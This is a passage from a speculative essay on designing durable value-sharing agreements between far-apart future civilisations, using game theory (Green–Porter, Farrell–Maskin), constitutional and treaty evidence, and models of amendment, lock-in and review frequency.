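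A second test can help enormously, but only if it does not repeat the first one's mistakes.

| Checks before anyone acts | False alarms a year | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 100 | 1% |
| Second test that shares a tenth of the first one's false alarms | about 10 | 9% |
| Second test with independent errors | 0.01 | 99% |

The history of candidate D suggests that a second test needs a different instrument that can also detect whatever might have caused the false alarm, as the James Webb telescope could. Two inspectors in the same settlement could compare their findings within hours, whereas the result of any new check would reach a telescope in another galaxy millions of years later.

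The parties could reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence, but they would miss more real breaches. The best balance depends on the clause. Delaying a hundred safe experiments would be worth accepting to prevent one that would set off vacuum decay. Taking away a settlement's territory should require stronger evidence, because a hundred wrongful punishments for each correct one would destroy support for the agreement.

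### Punishing when nobody has cheated

Earl and Andy cannot solve this problem by agreeing to ignore doubtful alarms. Edward Green and Robert Porter explained why in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984). They studied firms that secretly agree to keep prices high by limiting production. Each firm sees the market price but not how much the others produce. If the price falls, a rival may have cheated, or customers may have bought less.

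In Green and Porter's model, the firms cooperate until the price falls below an agreed level. They then fight a price war, producing more for a fixed time and lowering everyone's profits, before they cooperate again. This threat deters every firm from cheating, so the firms know that each price war follows an accidental fall in demand. They have to fight it anyway, because if they excused low prices, each firm could cheat and blame weak demand.

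The same reasoning applies to Earl and Andy. As before, each gets 2 in a round if both honour the trade and 1 if both stop. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 3. Suppose both value the next round at 90% of the present one. The monitor raises an alarm in 90% of rounds when somebody cheats and in 10% when nobody does. After an alarm, both stop trading for a fixed number of rounds.

Cheating gains a party 1 and raises the chance of punishment by 80 percentage points. If G is the loss from entering a punishment instead of another round of trade, the expected loss from cheating is 0.9 × 0.8 × G. When punishment lasts one round, G is about 0.92, so the expected loss is 0.66 and cheating is worthwhile. When it lasts two rounds, G is 1.62 and the expected loss is 1.17, so both parties stay honest.

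But they still face an average of one false alarm for every ten rounds of trade. Each leads to two rounds without trade, so they spend a sixth of all rounds punishing each other although neither has done anything wrong. If a round lasts as long as the response lag between Earth and Andromeda, each punishment lasts ten million years. With a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, they would spend only about 0.02% of rounds punishing each other. Better monitoring therefore makes the agreement more valuable even if nobody cheats.

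The firms in Green and Porter's model all see the same price, so they all know when a punishment starts and ends. Earl and Andy might see different evidence, and one could mistake the other's punishment for a new breach. An embedded inspector could prevent this by sending both the same dated report.

If the report also identifies the suspect, the parties can replace the break in trade with a fine. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin showed in 1994 that patient parties can avoid nearly all the waste when the evidence distinguishes one party's cheating from another's. An inspector that controlled the promised machines could collect the fine from Andy at once by running extra copies of Earl. Cheating raises Andy's chance of being fined by 80 percentage points, so a fine of 1.25 would cancel his gain of 1 and be enough to deter him. An honest Andy would still pay an average of 0.125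 a round for false alarms, but Earl would receive the value of the fine, and they could set the terms of the trade to compensate Andy in advance.

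## Allowing amendment without inviting renegotiation

Andy has a reason to keep his promises only if he expects to be penalized for breaking them. If he and Earl can change their agreement whenever both consent, they can also cancel the penalty after Andy has cheated. But they still need some way to change the agreement, because they will have got parts of it wrong.

Suppose the trade gives each party 2 a round, as before, and conflict would give each 1. Engineers then find a better way to run Earl's copies, and new terms would give each party 2.5. Both prefer the new terms, so the agreement should let them make the change.

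Now suppose Andy's settlement has grown so strong that conflict would give him 2.2 and Earl only 0.5. Andy threatens to end the trade unless Earl accepts the lopsided version described earlier, which gives Andy 2.4 and Earl 1.2. Earl would consent, because 1.2 is better than 0.5, but he would be worse off than under the terms he signed.

Both parties vote yes to an improvement and to a forced renegotiation alike, so requiring consent doesn't distinguish the two. Earl's vote depends on what he gets if he refuses. If an enforcer keeps the present terms in force until a new text passes, Earl compares the 1.2 he would get under the new terms with the 2 he gets now, and votes no. This works only if the enforcer is stronger than Andy.

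Cancelling a punishment is harder to prevent, because both parties may sincerely want it. Once conflict has begun, a return to trade would raise each party's payoff from 1 to 2. The agreement could allow amendments to change the penalty only for breaches that happen after the amendment. Without an enforcer, nobody would hold the parties to that rule, so they would need a punishment that they would not both want to cancel.

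### A punishment the victim wants to keep

Game theorists usually check that no single player would gain by abandoning a punishment. In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, Farrell and Maskin (1989) argued that this is not enough if the players can talk. Under grim trigger, Andy's first breach leads to conflict forever. Andy can propose that they resume trade instead, and Earl gains 1 a round by agreeing. But if Andy expects Earl to agree every time, he can cheat again whenever trade resumes.

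Farrell and Maskin call a plan weakly renegotiation-proof if it never puts the players on a path when both would prefer another path in the same plan. Bernheim and Ray (1989) independently reached the same definition in *Collective Dynamic Consistency in Repeated Games*.

A penance meets this definition. In the round after Andy cheats, he honours the trade and Earl does not, so Andy gets 0 and Earl gets 3. Then both go back to getting 2. If Andy asked to skip the penance, Earl would lose 1 by agreeing, so he would refuse.

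Andy also has to be willing to go through with it. Let δ be the weight a party gives to the next round relative to the present one. Cheating gains Andy 1 now and costs him 2 in the next round, so it does not pay if

2δ ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1/2.

If Andy refuses the penance, he owes it again in the next round. Refusing gives him 1 now instead of 0, because neither side honours the trade, but he then gets 0 instead of 2 in the next round. He therefore complies under the same condition, δ ≥ 1/2.

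Grim trigger also requires a δ of at least a half with these payoffs, so the penance requires no extra patience. Eric van Damme showed in 1989 that this holds for the prisoner's dilemma in general. Farrell and Maskin call the game atypical, because in many other games players can sustain less cooperation if they can renegotiate.

An agreement passes the general test if there is a suitable punishment for each party. While Andy is being punished, he must get less than the agreement normally gives him, even if he cheats on the punishment, and Earl must get at least as much as he normally does. In the penance, Andy can get at most 1 by cheating, which is less than his normal 2, and Earl gets 3. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found a mistake in Farrell and Maskin's proof that such punishments are sufficient, and repaired the proof with slightly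 more demanding conditions. The arithmetic above confirms the penance example without the theorem.

Very unequal deals can fail this test. Farrell and Maskin consider two firms that collude to keep prices high. If the firms compete by setting prices, their collusion is renegotiation-proof only if each gets at least about 32% of the profits. If they compete by choosing how much to produce, each needs at least a ninth. A firm that gets very little is hard to punish without also hurting its partner, so the partner would rather forgive it. But renegotiation-proofness does not guarantee fairness. In the prisoner's dilemma, even the deal that gives Andy 2.4 and Earl 1.2 can pass.

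Economists have not agreed on a definition of "renegotiation-proof." A plan can be weakly renegotiation-proof even if both players would prefer an entirely different plan. Farrell and Maskin's stricter definition rules this out. The penance also meets this definition if the parties are patient enough, but in some games no plan does. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* calls the subject a longstanding challenge and models the negotiations themselves. Acceptable outcomes always exist under this approach.

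Farrell and Maskin also doubt that their definitions suit more than two players, because some players might make a deal that leaves out the rest. Suppose ten galaxies have promised to stop trading with Andy if he cheats Earl. Andy can privately offer to resume trade with each one, and each gains by accepting, but Earl has no say. The agreement could give the ten a share of Andy's penance, so that they too would lose something by letting him off.

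Earl gains 1 whenever Andy has to serve a penance, so he would profit from a false accusation. Someone other than Earl should therefore decide whether Andy has cheated.

### An enforcer that takes no requests

An enforcer could carry out the agreed penalty whatever the parties ask, which would make even a punishment that hurt everyone credible. Peter DeMarzo modelled something similar in 1988 by letting any player insist, at any time, on returning to the original plan. According to Farrell and Maskin's summary, sufficiently patient players in a large class of two-player games can then sustain any outcome that leaves each better off than the worst the other could impose.

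Geir Asheim (1989) found that a rule of this kind can make the players afraid to renegotiate. Suppose Earl and Andy agree privately to ignore a punishment. Earl could then cheat Andy and invoke the original plan, which has no penalty for breaking a private deal to evade it.

Distance has a similar effect without any enforcer. A penance of one round, or about five million years, would be over by the time Andy got an answer to a request for mercy. But if Earl had given a representative in Andromeda the power to forgive breaches, Andy could negotiate a pardon there without the wait. Earl should therefore let his inspector send reports and seize machines, but not grant pardons.

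An enforcer without discretion also carries out mistaken punishments. An innocent Andy loses 2 in a round of penance while Earl gains only 1, so the error destroys 1 of the 4 units the trade would have produced. Repaying Andy by having Earl do penance would be worse. Andy would gain only 1 per round, so making up his loss would take two rounds, in which Earl would lose 4. Permanent punishments are the most dangerous. With a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 rounds, grim trigger would permanently end an honest trade after 10,000 rounds on average.

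An error does less harm if the enforcer catches it before the penance starts. It could freeze the disputed machines for a thousand years, only 0.02% of a five-million-year round, while it checks the evidence. The enforcer could also reverse a verdict later, but only on proof of a kind the parties had specified in advance, never merely because they asked.

This exception works better with a penance than with mutual conflict. If a punishment hurts both parties, both have a reason to forge evidence of Andy's innocence, and nobody has a reason to expose the forgery. Under a penance, Earl would challenge forged evidence. He would also challenge genuine evidence, so the enforcer would still have to judge for itself, but it would hear both sides.

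### How long an amendment takes

In a galaxy with a radius of 50,000 light-years and a government at its centre, a proposal takes 50,000 years to reach the most distant settlements. Their votes take another 50,000 years to come back, and the announcement of the result takes 50,000 more to reach them. The whole process lasts 150,000 years, or 200,000 if the idea comes from a settlement at the edge. If each settlement debated the proposal for a thousand years before voting, this would add less than 1% to the total.

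| Where the amendment applies | Time for proposal, vote and announcement |
|---|---|
| Stars within 10 light-years of the capital | 30 years |
| A galaxy with a radius of 50,000 light-years | 150,000 years |
| The Milky Way and Andromeda | 7.5 million years |
| Regions 1 billion light-years apart today | more than 3 billion years |
| Regions more than 5.5 billion light-years apart today | the announcement never arrives |

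If each settlement instead sent its vote directly to all the others, those at the edge would still wait 150,000 years, since votes from the opposite edge have to cross the whole galaxy. But no settlement would have to trust a central counting office.

After the centre counts the votes, the result will take 50,000 years to reach the most distant settlement. The parties can avoid having two versions of a rule in force at once by having the amendment take effect on a date when every settlement will have heard. A change to territorial boundaries should wait for such a date, because two settlements that follow different maps might both claim the same star. A new safeguard for experiments can take effect in each settlement as soon as the news arrives.

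Some urgent messages don't need a vote. Forethought suggests that if someone discovers a new way to destroy the universe, all the nightwatchmen should receive the information so that they can watch for it. The code already forbids destroying the universe, so the warning would not amend it. Without a vote, a warning from the centre would reach the edge in 50,000 years instead of 150,000. It should go only to the nightwatchmen, since anyone else who read it would learn how to cause the disaster.

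Settlements will also adopt changes without knowing what others have adopted. Suppose settlements on one side of the galaxy decide that a person and his digital copy share one claim to resources, while those on the other side give each a separate claim. If the two groups are 100,000 light-years apart, neither will hear of the other's decision for 100,000 years, and by then billions of people may have planned their lives around each rule.

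A sensible first precaution is to let local amendments apply only to local matters. For changes to the common text, each amendment could include the fingerprint of the version it alters. An enforcer that received two amendments to the same version would know that they were drafted separately, and could keep the old version in force until a joint vote chose between them. Giving priority to the amendment with the earlier date would be simpler, but it would give settlements a reason to falsify dates. Giving priority to the one that reached the centre first would favour the settlements nearest the centre.

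Regions far apart can amend their agreement only a limited number of times. Regions a billion light-years apart can exchange messages for only eight more round trips. Proposing an amendment and voting on it takes one round trip, and the announcement of the result can travel with the next proposal. The regions could therefore complete seven amendments in sequence, or fewer if one of them is still waiting for its settlers to arrive.

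Regions between 5.5 and 8.25 billion light-years apart could vote on a proposal but would never learn the result. Beyond 8.25 billion light-years no reply can return in time, so a region would have no say in any amendment that reached it. A fair rule would be that no amendment binds a region whose vote could not have counted. The other regions would also have to leave that region out of the vote total, or its silence might block every amendment.

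The parties can do better by fixing the question and the date of the vote before departure. Each region can then send its vote without waiting for a proposal, and both can work out the result by the same formula. The votes only have to cross the distance once, so this could work for regions up to 16.5 billion light-years apart.

### Who can change an enforcer's instructions

Forethought proposes that nightwatchmen accept policy updates from "legitimate authorities". If everyone voted for a new prohibition, for example, the nightwatchmen in every star system would adopt it. Anyone who could imitate those authorities could command every nightwatchman without fighting any of them.

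An enforcer should therefore check the votes and not just an announcement from the centre. If each of a hundred billion star systems signed a 1,000-byte vote, the full set would be 100 terabytes, which fits on a few ordinary hard drives today. A forger could then pass a false amendment only by stealing enough signing keys to win the vote.

Suppose there are 100 parties, an amendment needs 67 signatures, and a thief has an independent 1% chance of stealing each party's key. The chance of stealing enough keys to forge an amendment is about 2 in 10^108. But if all the parties use the same signature method, and there is a 1% chance that somebody learns to break it, the risk of forgery is 1%. To reduce that risk, the parties could require two signatures based on different mathematics, or use the secret one-time keys that protect an inspector's reports.

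An attacker might also resend a genuine amendment that the parties have since repealed. An enforcer can reject it if each amendment includes the fingerprint of the version it changes. Blocking a genuine amendment is easier than forging one, so the authorities, like an embedded inspector, should send messages on a fixed schedule.

Before applying any amendment, the enforcer could wait to compare it with what its neighbours had received, so that a forger would have to deceive the whole neighbourhood at once. Exchanging messages with settlements 500 light-years away takes 1,000 years, which is short compared with the 150,000 years the amendment took to arrive.

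A vote can be unfair even if the signatures are genuine. A party could win by copying its supporters if every digital person has a vote, or by founding many tiny settlements if every settlement has one. The agreement should therefore give each party a fixed number of votes at departure, however many successors it later has. The enforcer should also reject votes obtained by threats or conquest, though detecting these would require a good deal of surveillance.

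### How many must agree

If amendments require unanimous consent, no party has to accept a change that makes it worse off. But when there are many parties, at least one will almost always object. If each of n parties independently has a 1% chance of blocking a proposal, it passes with probability 0.99^n.

The table compares unanimity with rules that let an amendment pass despite some objections. The last column assumes that the smallest group able to pass an amendment uses it to take everything from the other parties. If passing an amendment takes a fraction q of the parties, and all began with equal shares, each member's holdings grow by a fraction (1 − q)/q of their original size.

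| Votes needed | Chance of passing, 100 parties | Chance of passing, 1,000 parties | Gain from taking everything from the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | almost 100% | almost 100% | 96% |
| 67% | almost 100% | almost 100% | 49% |
| 97% | 98% | almost 100% | 3% |
| 100% | 37% | 0.004% | none |

With 1,000 parties, only about one proposal in 23,000 would pass unanimously. If a galaxy voted on proposals one at a time, an amendment would pass about once every 3.5 billion years on average. The parties could vote on many proposals at once, but they could also grow more different and object more often. If each party's chance of objecting rose to 5%, even 100 parties would pass only 0.6% of proposals.

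Real objections would not be independent or entirely sincere. A party that likes an amendment might still threaten to block it unless the others compensate it. With 100 parties, each can demand most of the amendment's gains, and there is not enough to satisfy them all.

Majority rule avoids this but leaves minorities unprotected. A majority could vote to stop running Earl's copies once he had delivered all the hedonium he owed. The allocation may also never settle. Suppose three parties have one unit each. Two of them can vote to take everything and hold 1.5 each. The loser can then offer one of the winners 2 units to vote with it, which leaves the loser with 1 and the other winner with nothing. Somebody can always propose another division that two of the three prefer.

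Requiring approval from 97% of the parties would reduce the motive for taking others' property to almost nothing while letting nearly all harmless amendments pass. But 97 parties out of 100 could still take everything from three unpopular ones, and might want to for reasons other than profit. Different clauses therefore need different rules. A simple majority could change the format of reports, and 97% could add a danger to the list that enforcers watch for. An amendment that reduces a party's territory or releases others from their promises to it should also need that party's consent.

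### Clauses that no vote can change

Some constitutions put certain principles beyond amendment. Germany's Basic Law normally allows amendments by a two-thirds vote in both legislative chambers. But Article 79(3) forbids any amendment that affects the division of the country into states, their part in making laws, or the principles of Articles 1 and 20, which protect human dignity and establish Germany as a democratic and social federal state. Legislators have amended the Basic Law more than 60 times since it took effect in 1949 without removing these principles.

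If Earl and Andy made the torture ban unamendable, some threats would also become pointless. Andy would gain nothing by frightening Earl into agreeing to weaken the ban, because nobody's consent could change it.

The clause would also have to cover itself. Otherwise a majority could repeal it and then pass the amendment it forbids. Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law does not mention itself, though German lawyers generally hold that it is protected too. Article 146 still leaves a way around it, since the Basic Law will cease to apply when the German people freely adopt a new constitution.

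How much an unamendable clause protects depends on the body that applies it. In 1970, Germany's Constitutional Court upheld an amendment that let the state tap telephones without telling the people concerned or allowing review by the ordinary courts. Three judges dissented, arguing that the constitution's unamendable clause, Article 79(3), forbade it. The wording of the protected articles had not changed, but the judges disagreed about how much those articles protected.

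The greater danger is that the founders will make a mistake permanent. Forethought warns that a code that is too broad and too hard to update could close off moral progress, while one that is too minimal or too easy to update would let rogue actors evade or rewrite it. Andy might find that some minds the torture ban protects were never capable of suffering, and that he could have used their machines for hedonium. If the agreement could not be amended, nobody could narrow the ban, even if every party agreed with him.

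The parties could allow changes in one direction only, so that a vote could extend the torture ban to new kinds of mind but never withdraw protection from any. This would suit a torture ban because protecting too many minds is usually a less serious mistake than protecting too few. It would not work for dividing territory, because any change that strengthens one party's claim weakens another's. It seems wisest to make very few clauses unamendable, and to choose ones the parties would want whatever they later learned. A ban on destroying the universe is a good candidate, but the exchange rate between hedonium and copies of Earl should stay amendable.

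### What constitutions and treaties show

The best evidence on how long basic laws last comes from a database of national constitutions. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) recorded the contents of constitutions and when they began and ended, and tested which conditions made them more likely to end. They concluded that wars and other crises destabilise constitutions, and that ambitious leaders are a principal threat. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, reports that only half of constitutions last more than nineteen years, but that good design can substantially lower the risk of a constitution ending. Among other features, they favour a reasonably easy amendment procedure.

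Ginsburg and Melton's main example is Norway. In a paper for the 200th anniversary of its constitution, they credited the document's long life to how easily Norwegians can change it, according to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014). Only 14 of about 900 national constitutions had reached the age of 100, though many of the others were too young to have had the chance. Norway still requires a two-thirds vote after an intervening election to pass an amendment, and the amendment may not contradict the constitution's principles.

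It is less clear how much the formal rules matter. *Toward a Theory of Constitutional Amendment* compared the constitutions of the 50 American states with 32 national ones, and found an equation that predicted their amendment rates fairly closely. But *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2015) studied 790 constitutions and found that the formal difficulty of amendment had no statistically significant effect on how often countries amended them. Ginsburg and Melton, who wrote it, suggest that a country's habits matter more than its rules. If so, parties in different galaxies that copied Norway's amendment clause might not get Norway's results.

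Peace and prosperity may also explain the link between amendment and longevity in constitutions, since they may make it easier for countries both to agree on amendments and to keep their constitutions. The time spans are hardly comparable either. The American constitution, usually considered the oldest national one still in force, has lasted less than a six-hundredth of the time that one amendment would take in a galaxy.

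When people on Earth cannot amend a constitution that no longer suits them, they may replace or overthrow it, which is one reason rigid constitutions might not last long. Settlers could not overthrow an agreement that a much stronger enforcer was protecting, so a rigid agreement could last as long as a flexible one, however badly it suited them. The parties would still need a way to amend the agreement, but to keep mistakes from becoming permanent rather than to help it last.

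States often keep treaties flexible by limiting how long they last or by allowing members to leave. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos, 2009) studies this using random samples of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security from the United Nations' treaty register. At least two trained readers independently answered more than 500 questions about each agreement and disagreed on about 4% of those with numerical answers. Other people judged what problem each agreement was meant to solve, so that their opinions would not affect the record of its terms. In two-thirds of the first 145 agreements, the states had been unsure how future events would change the benefits of cooperating.

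In the book that followed, Koremenos reports that the typical agreement has a fixed duration and lets members withdraw. More than 80% of economic agreements have a fixed duration, compared with just over half of environmental ones. *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, an earlier paper by Koremenos, found that states choose a fixed duration more often when they are more uncertain about the future and more averse to risk. States have to write in a right to withdraw because the Vienna Convention, which sets out the general law of treaties, presumes that they may not leave a treaty that doesn't mention withdrawal.

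An exit clause can also delay a party that wants to leave. The Paris Agreement on climate change did not let countries give notice of withdrawal for its first three years, and withdrawal then took effect a year after notice. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but it could not do so until 4 November 2020. It rejoined 107 days later under a new president.

The parties to a value-sharing agreement would be even more uncertain than the states in Koremenos's sample, and this uncertainty seems to favour a fixed duration and a right to leave. But a state that leaves a trade treaty mainly gives up future benefits, and its partners can respond within months. If Earl had run hedonium for five million years in return for copies that Andy had promised to run afterwards, a right to withdraw would let Andy keep the benefit without running the copies. The agreement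 would have to make a party fulfil its outstanding obligations before it could leave, and an enforcer in Andromeda would have to ensure that it did.

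## Deciding how much to bind and for how long

Whatever makes an agreement last also preserves its mistakes. Error correction protects a badly worded torture ban as reliably as a well-worded one, and an enforcer strong enough to stop one party from cheating can also stop everyone else from fixing the terms. The parties have to decide how much to make permanent when they know less than almost anyone who will live with the result.

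### The case for binding little

The founders might be wrong about what matters. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) compares people who make binding agreements early to children, whom most societies stop from marrying or taking on debt because they may not grasp the consequences. The essay separates two kinds of regret. Someone who insures a house that never burns down has lost money but made no mistake, while someone who sells a claim to a galaxy because he cannot imagine a use for it, and later thinks of several, reasoned badly at the time. Only the second kind of regret counts against binding early. That regret would be especially painful if machines did all the work, because he could not earn the money to buy the galaxy back.

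A lasting agreement can also make a temporary advantage permanent. If star systems go to whoever arrives first, the groups that are strongest at the time keep them, and an auction favours the richest, as Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* points out. An agreement that simply records such a division also provides a way to enforce it.

Most of the people affected by the agreement will have no say in it. *How to make the future better* quotes a letter in which Thomas Jefferson told James Madison that the earth "belongs always to the living generation", and that every constitution and law should therefore expire after 19 years. The same essay predicts that almost all future beings will be digital, and none of them will take part in the negotiations. Even the copies of Earl would be bound by an agreement that only the original Earl had accepted.

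Waiting can lead to better terms, but only if the parties are still able to choose them later. Suppose the parties have a 60% chance of choosing good terms now and a 90% chance after a thousand years of thought, and bad terms are worth nothing. Waiting then looks 50% better. But if there is a probability r that somebody seizes everything in the meantime, the chance of a good outcome after waiting is 0.9(1 − r), which is below 0.6 when r exceeds one third.

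### What happens if nobody binds anything

Refusing to sign an agreement does not keep the future open. *Persistent Path-Dependence*, by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes seven developments that could make the effects of this century's events last about as long as civilisation does.

| Development | What no longer causes change |
|---|---|
| AI-run institutions | Officials who die or reinterpret the rules |
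| Immortality | Rulers handing over to successors |
| Designed successors | Children who disagree with their parents |
| Self-modification | Evidence and arguments, for people who have fixed their own beliefs |
| Technological maturity | Inventions that upset the balance of power |
| Concentrated power | Competition from outside |
| Easy defence | Conquest |

MacAskill argues that the future could become fixed even if nothing in history has stayed fixed for long, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. Past rulers died, could not choose their successors' values and faced constant surprises, but technology could remove each of those limits. His personal estimate is that the variance in how good the future might be will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. Most of the seven developments, including immortal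 rulers and easily defended galaxies, would need no treaty to fix the future.

Even a brief hold on power might be enough to secure it for the long term. A government that can stay in power for 10 years might use them to secure the next 20, and those to secure another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how quickly the government gets better at keeping power. Twenty-seven such terms, each twice as long as the last, add up to more than a billion years. If the government has a 10% chance of losing power in every term, it has only a 6% chance of lasting through all of them. If the risk starts at 10% and halves with each term, that chance is about 81%.

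Without rules for space, the default would probably be that the first country or company to grab resources holds them indefinitely, an arrangement called "seizers keepers". *How to make the future better* describes this as reasonably likely, but very unlikely to be the best way to allocate resources.

A weak agreement can be worse than none for a party that relies on it. With the payoffs used earlier, Earl gets 2 if both sides honour the trade, 1 if neither does and 0 if only he does. He therefore gains from signing and keeping his side only if the other side is more than 50% likely to keep theirs.

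Some good bargains are also available only while nobody knows who will come out ahead. Forethought gives the example of the United States and China, each with a 50% chance of gaining an overwhelming advantage. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Suppose each side's utility is the logarithm of its resources, so that every tenfold increase is equally valuable. The gamble is then worth the same to each as a guaranteed

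√(10,000 × 1) = 100 units.

An equal split would give each side 5,000 units. If one side's chance of winning is p, it values the gamble at 10,000^p units, so it refuses an equal split once p exceeds about 92%.

Parties that sign early know less about what they are agreeing to, but signing early can also reduce the influence of unequal power. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* argues that deals made under shared ignorance tend to reflect mutual benefit rather than bargaining power. This is a good reason to fix the shares early, but not to decide early how they may be used.

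### Whether anything could last that long

In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that whoever runs the expansion into space might determine who governs the settlements for tens of billions of years. He imagined digital people in a virtual world that resets to an earlier state whenever its ruler is about to lose power.

Hanson (2021), in *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?*, objects that this would be ruinously expensive. He expects digital people to do nearly all the work, including building and powering the computers they run on. Workers restored from a copy made generations ago would not know how to use the current equipment. Spies and censorship would lower output further, and the regime would lose to rivals without them. Hanson does worry about two exceptions. A government of the whole civilisation would have no rivals, and a regime that could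 defend itself with very few resources would not need to fear them.

Karnofsky replied that a reset could restore people's minds while keeping the results of their research. He also thought that some features of a society, such as its ideology, might take little effort to preserve. In a later essay, *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky (2021) conceded that military competition could keep societies changing, but noted that it might also have a predictable result, with the most productive and aggressive beings filling the galaxy.

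Hanson's second exception may be the norm between galaxies. If one unit of defence stops ten units of attack, a regime could hold off an equally large rival with 10% of its resources and spend the other 90% on spies and resets. If one unit of defence stopped only 1.1 units of attack, the regime could spend only 9% on them.

A value-sharing agreement could create something like Hanson's first exception. An enforcer that prevents conquest also protects the worst-run settlements from rivals that might have replaced their rulers. The parties cannot assume that competition will remove a bad regime if the agreement forbids conquest, the most effective form of competition.

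Karnofsky also points out that an open society has endless chances to close, while one that closes even briefly may never reopen. If an open civilisation has a 1% chance of closing in each century, its chance of staying open for 100,000 years is about 0.004%. Anyone who wants the future to stay open therefore has a reason to support a binding rule that stops any group from closing it.

An agreement might also fail immediately if present property claims do not survive superintelligence, and the essay *on owning galaxies* expresses doubt that they will. Neither Hanson nor Karnofsky has evidence from a society that could reset its citizens. The parties should therefore draft terms that would do little harm whether they lasted or failed.

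### Designs between the extremes

| Design | Error it guards against | Error it lets in |
|---|---|---|
| Short universal code | Imposing the founders' morality on everyone | Harms that the code does not list |
| Expiry unless renewed | Ignorant terms that last forever | The stronger party dictates the renewal |
| Review on set dates | Mistakes that nobody noticed at first | One party captures a review |
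| Binding only the procedure | Fixing an answer too early | A majority breaks a promise, or the procedure is bad |
| Switch-off after isolation | Permanent rule by an enforcer that nobody needs | Local cruelty, and breaches of promises still owed |

Forethought thinks the nightwatchman's short code may be close to the least lock-in that could avoid catastrophe. Even if the code seems too intrusive, it is less so than filling the universe with hedonium or letting one wise AI make every important decision. Its weakness is that it allows any misery within a settlement short of astronomical suffering.

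A short code might also grow. A ban on destroying the universe could come to cover research that might lead to a weapon, and then the teaching of the physics behind it. Each step could seem a reasonable reading of the one before. The parties could slow this growth by limiting the enforcer's powers as well as listing the acts it must prevent. For example, they might let it stop experiments but never lectures.

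Temporary commitments work best before anyone leaves. *How to make the future better* recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse after a set period, such as 20 years, unless people renew them. The period could instead be defined as a fixed amount of computation, which would matter if some minds ran faster than others. A mind running at a thousand times human speed would experience 20,000 years in a 20-year term.

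The essay's example of success is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global communications satellite network. It began under interim agreements, and their temporary status helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. After five years its members started to negotiate permanent agreements, which took effect four years later. The ban on launching before the terms are ready could be a similar interim agreement. But a 20-year term would be useless across a galaxy, where a single vote takes 150,000 years.

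An expiry date also helps whichever party is stronger when the agreement lapses. Suppose the two powers in Forethought's example agree to an equal split that lapses after 20 years, and by then one of them has a 95% chance of winning a contest. The weaker side would accept anything above 10,000^0.05, or about 1.6 units. If the stronger side takes 9,990 and leaves 10, and each side is equally likely at signing to become the stronger one, the agreement is worth only about 316 units to each, compared with 5,000 for a permanent split. Forethought adds that both sides might race to be the stronger one before the expiry date, which could destroy the agreement early.

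A review avoids part of this problem if the old terms continue until the parties agree on new ones. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years but did not expire then. According to Forethought, the signatories wanted this provision partly because they did not know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be.

The parties could instead bind only the way they make decisions. According to Forethought's lock-in paper, an AI-run institution could ensure that civilisation makes its major decisions democratically. Voters could then correct the founders' moral errors. But a majority could also break promises made to a minority, so this design suits questions that affect everyone better than bargains between particular parties.

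A bad procedure may be the hardest mistake to correct. Researchers have known for decades of better voting methods than picking whoever gets the most votes, yet *How to make the future better* finds that major institutions have adopted almost none of them. It argues that those who benefit from the old method resist a new one because it changes who holds power. The founders should therefore test several procedures in simulation before choosing one, rather than expect voters to replace a bad one later.

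Switching enforcers off after a set time would limit how long people live under them. Forethought suggests that most lives might come after the galaxy groups have lost contact, when a disaster in one can no longer spread to the others. If life in an isolated group lasted ten trillion years, enforcers that switched off after 150 billion years would be present for only 1.5% of that time. Forethought accepts that this arrangement would not prevent vast suffering inside each group.

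Earl and Andy would need to switch off their enforcer more selectively. Their galaxies will never lose contact, so vacuum decay in Andromeda could still reach the Milky Way, and Andy would still owe Earl his copies. The enforcer could stop inspecting launches once no probe could reach another group, but keep guarding against torture, vacuum decay and broken contracts. If it switched off completely after billions of years as the strongest power, control would also pass to whoever was next strongest, unless the settlement had prepared a government to take over.

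The parties can also limit how much they could lose through a mistake. Forethought suggests capping the share of future resources that anyone can commit early, for example at 10%. If Earl and Andy each committed a tenth of their resources, they would lose at most that tenth in a foolish deal, but a wise deal would bring only a tenth of the possible gains. Forethought also proposes a clause that voids a deal if a later AI finds that it was badly conceived, given what the parties could have known at the time. Such a clause gives the losing side a reason to claim the deal was a mistake, so it should also require that side to return anything it has already received.

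### How often to review

Each review lets the parties correct mistakes, but it also gives one party an opportunity to take control of the agreement by bribing delegates, forging votes or threatening the others. Suppose each review carries an independent 0.1% chance of a permanent takeover. The chance that no party has taken control after n reviews is then 0.999^n. The table applies this formula to an agreement that lasts a million years.

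| Time between reviews | Number of reviews | Chance that nobody captures one | Average wait to correct a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 10,000 | 0.005% | 50 years |
| 1,000 years | 1,000 | 37% | 500 years |
| 10,000 years | 100 | 90% | 5,000 years |
| 100,000 years | 10 | 99% | 50,000 years |

Frequent review corrects errors sooner but creates more opportunities for capture. Distance limits how often reviews can happen, but not enough to keep that risk low. A galaxy-wide civilization that held a review every 150,000 years, as often as its messages allowed, would hold about 6,700 in a billion years and have roughly a one-in-800 chance of avoiding capture.

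A review is worth holding if the expected gain from correcting mistakes exceeds the expected loss from capture. Suppose each review has a 0.1% chance of being captured, and a captured review would lose the other parties half of everything the agreement protects. The expected loss from each review is then 0.05% of the total value. If a typical mistake wastes 1% of that value, a review is worthwhile only if it has more than a 5% chance of finding and correcting one. If the first review has a 50% chance and each later one has half the chance of the one before, the first four are worth holding and the fifth, at about 3%, is not. A review that could change only a tenth of the terms would put a tenth as much at risk, so any chance above 0.5% of correcting a mistake would justify it.

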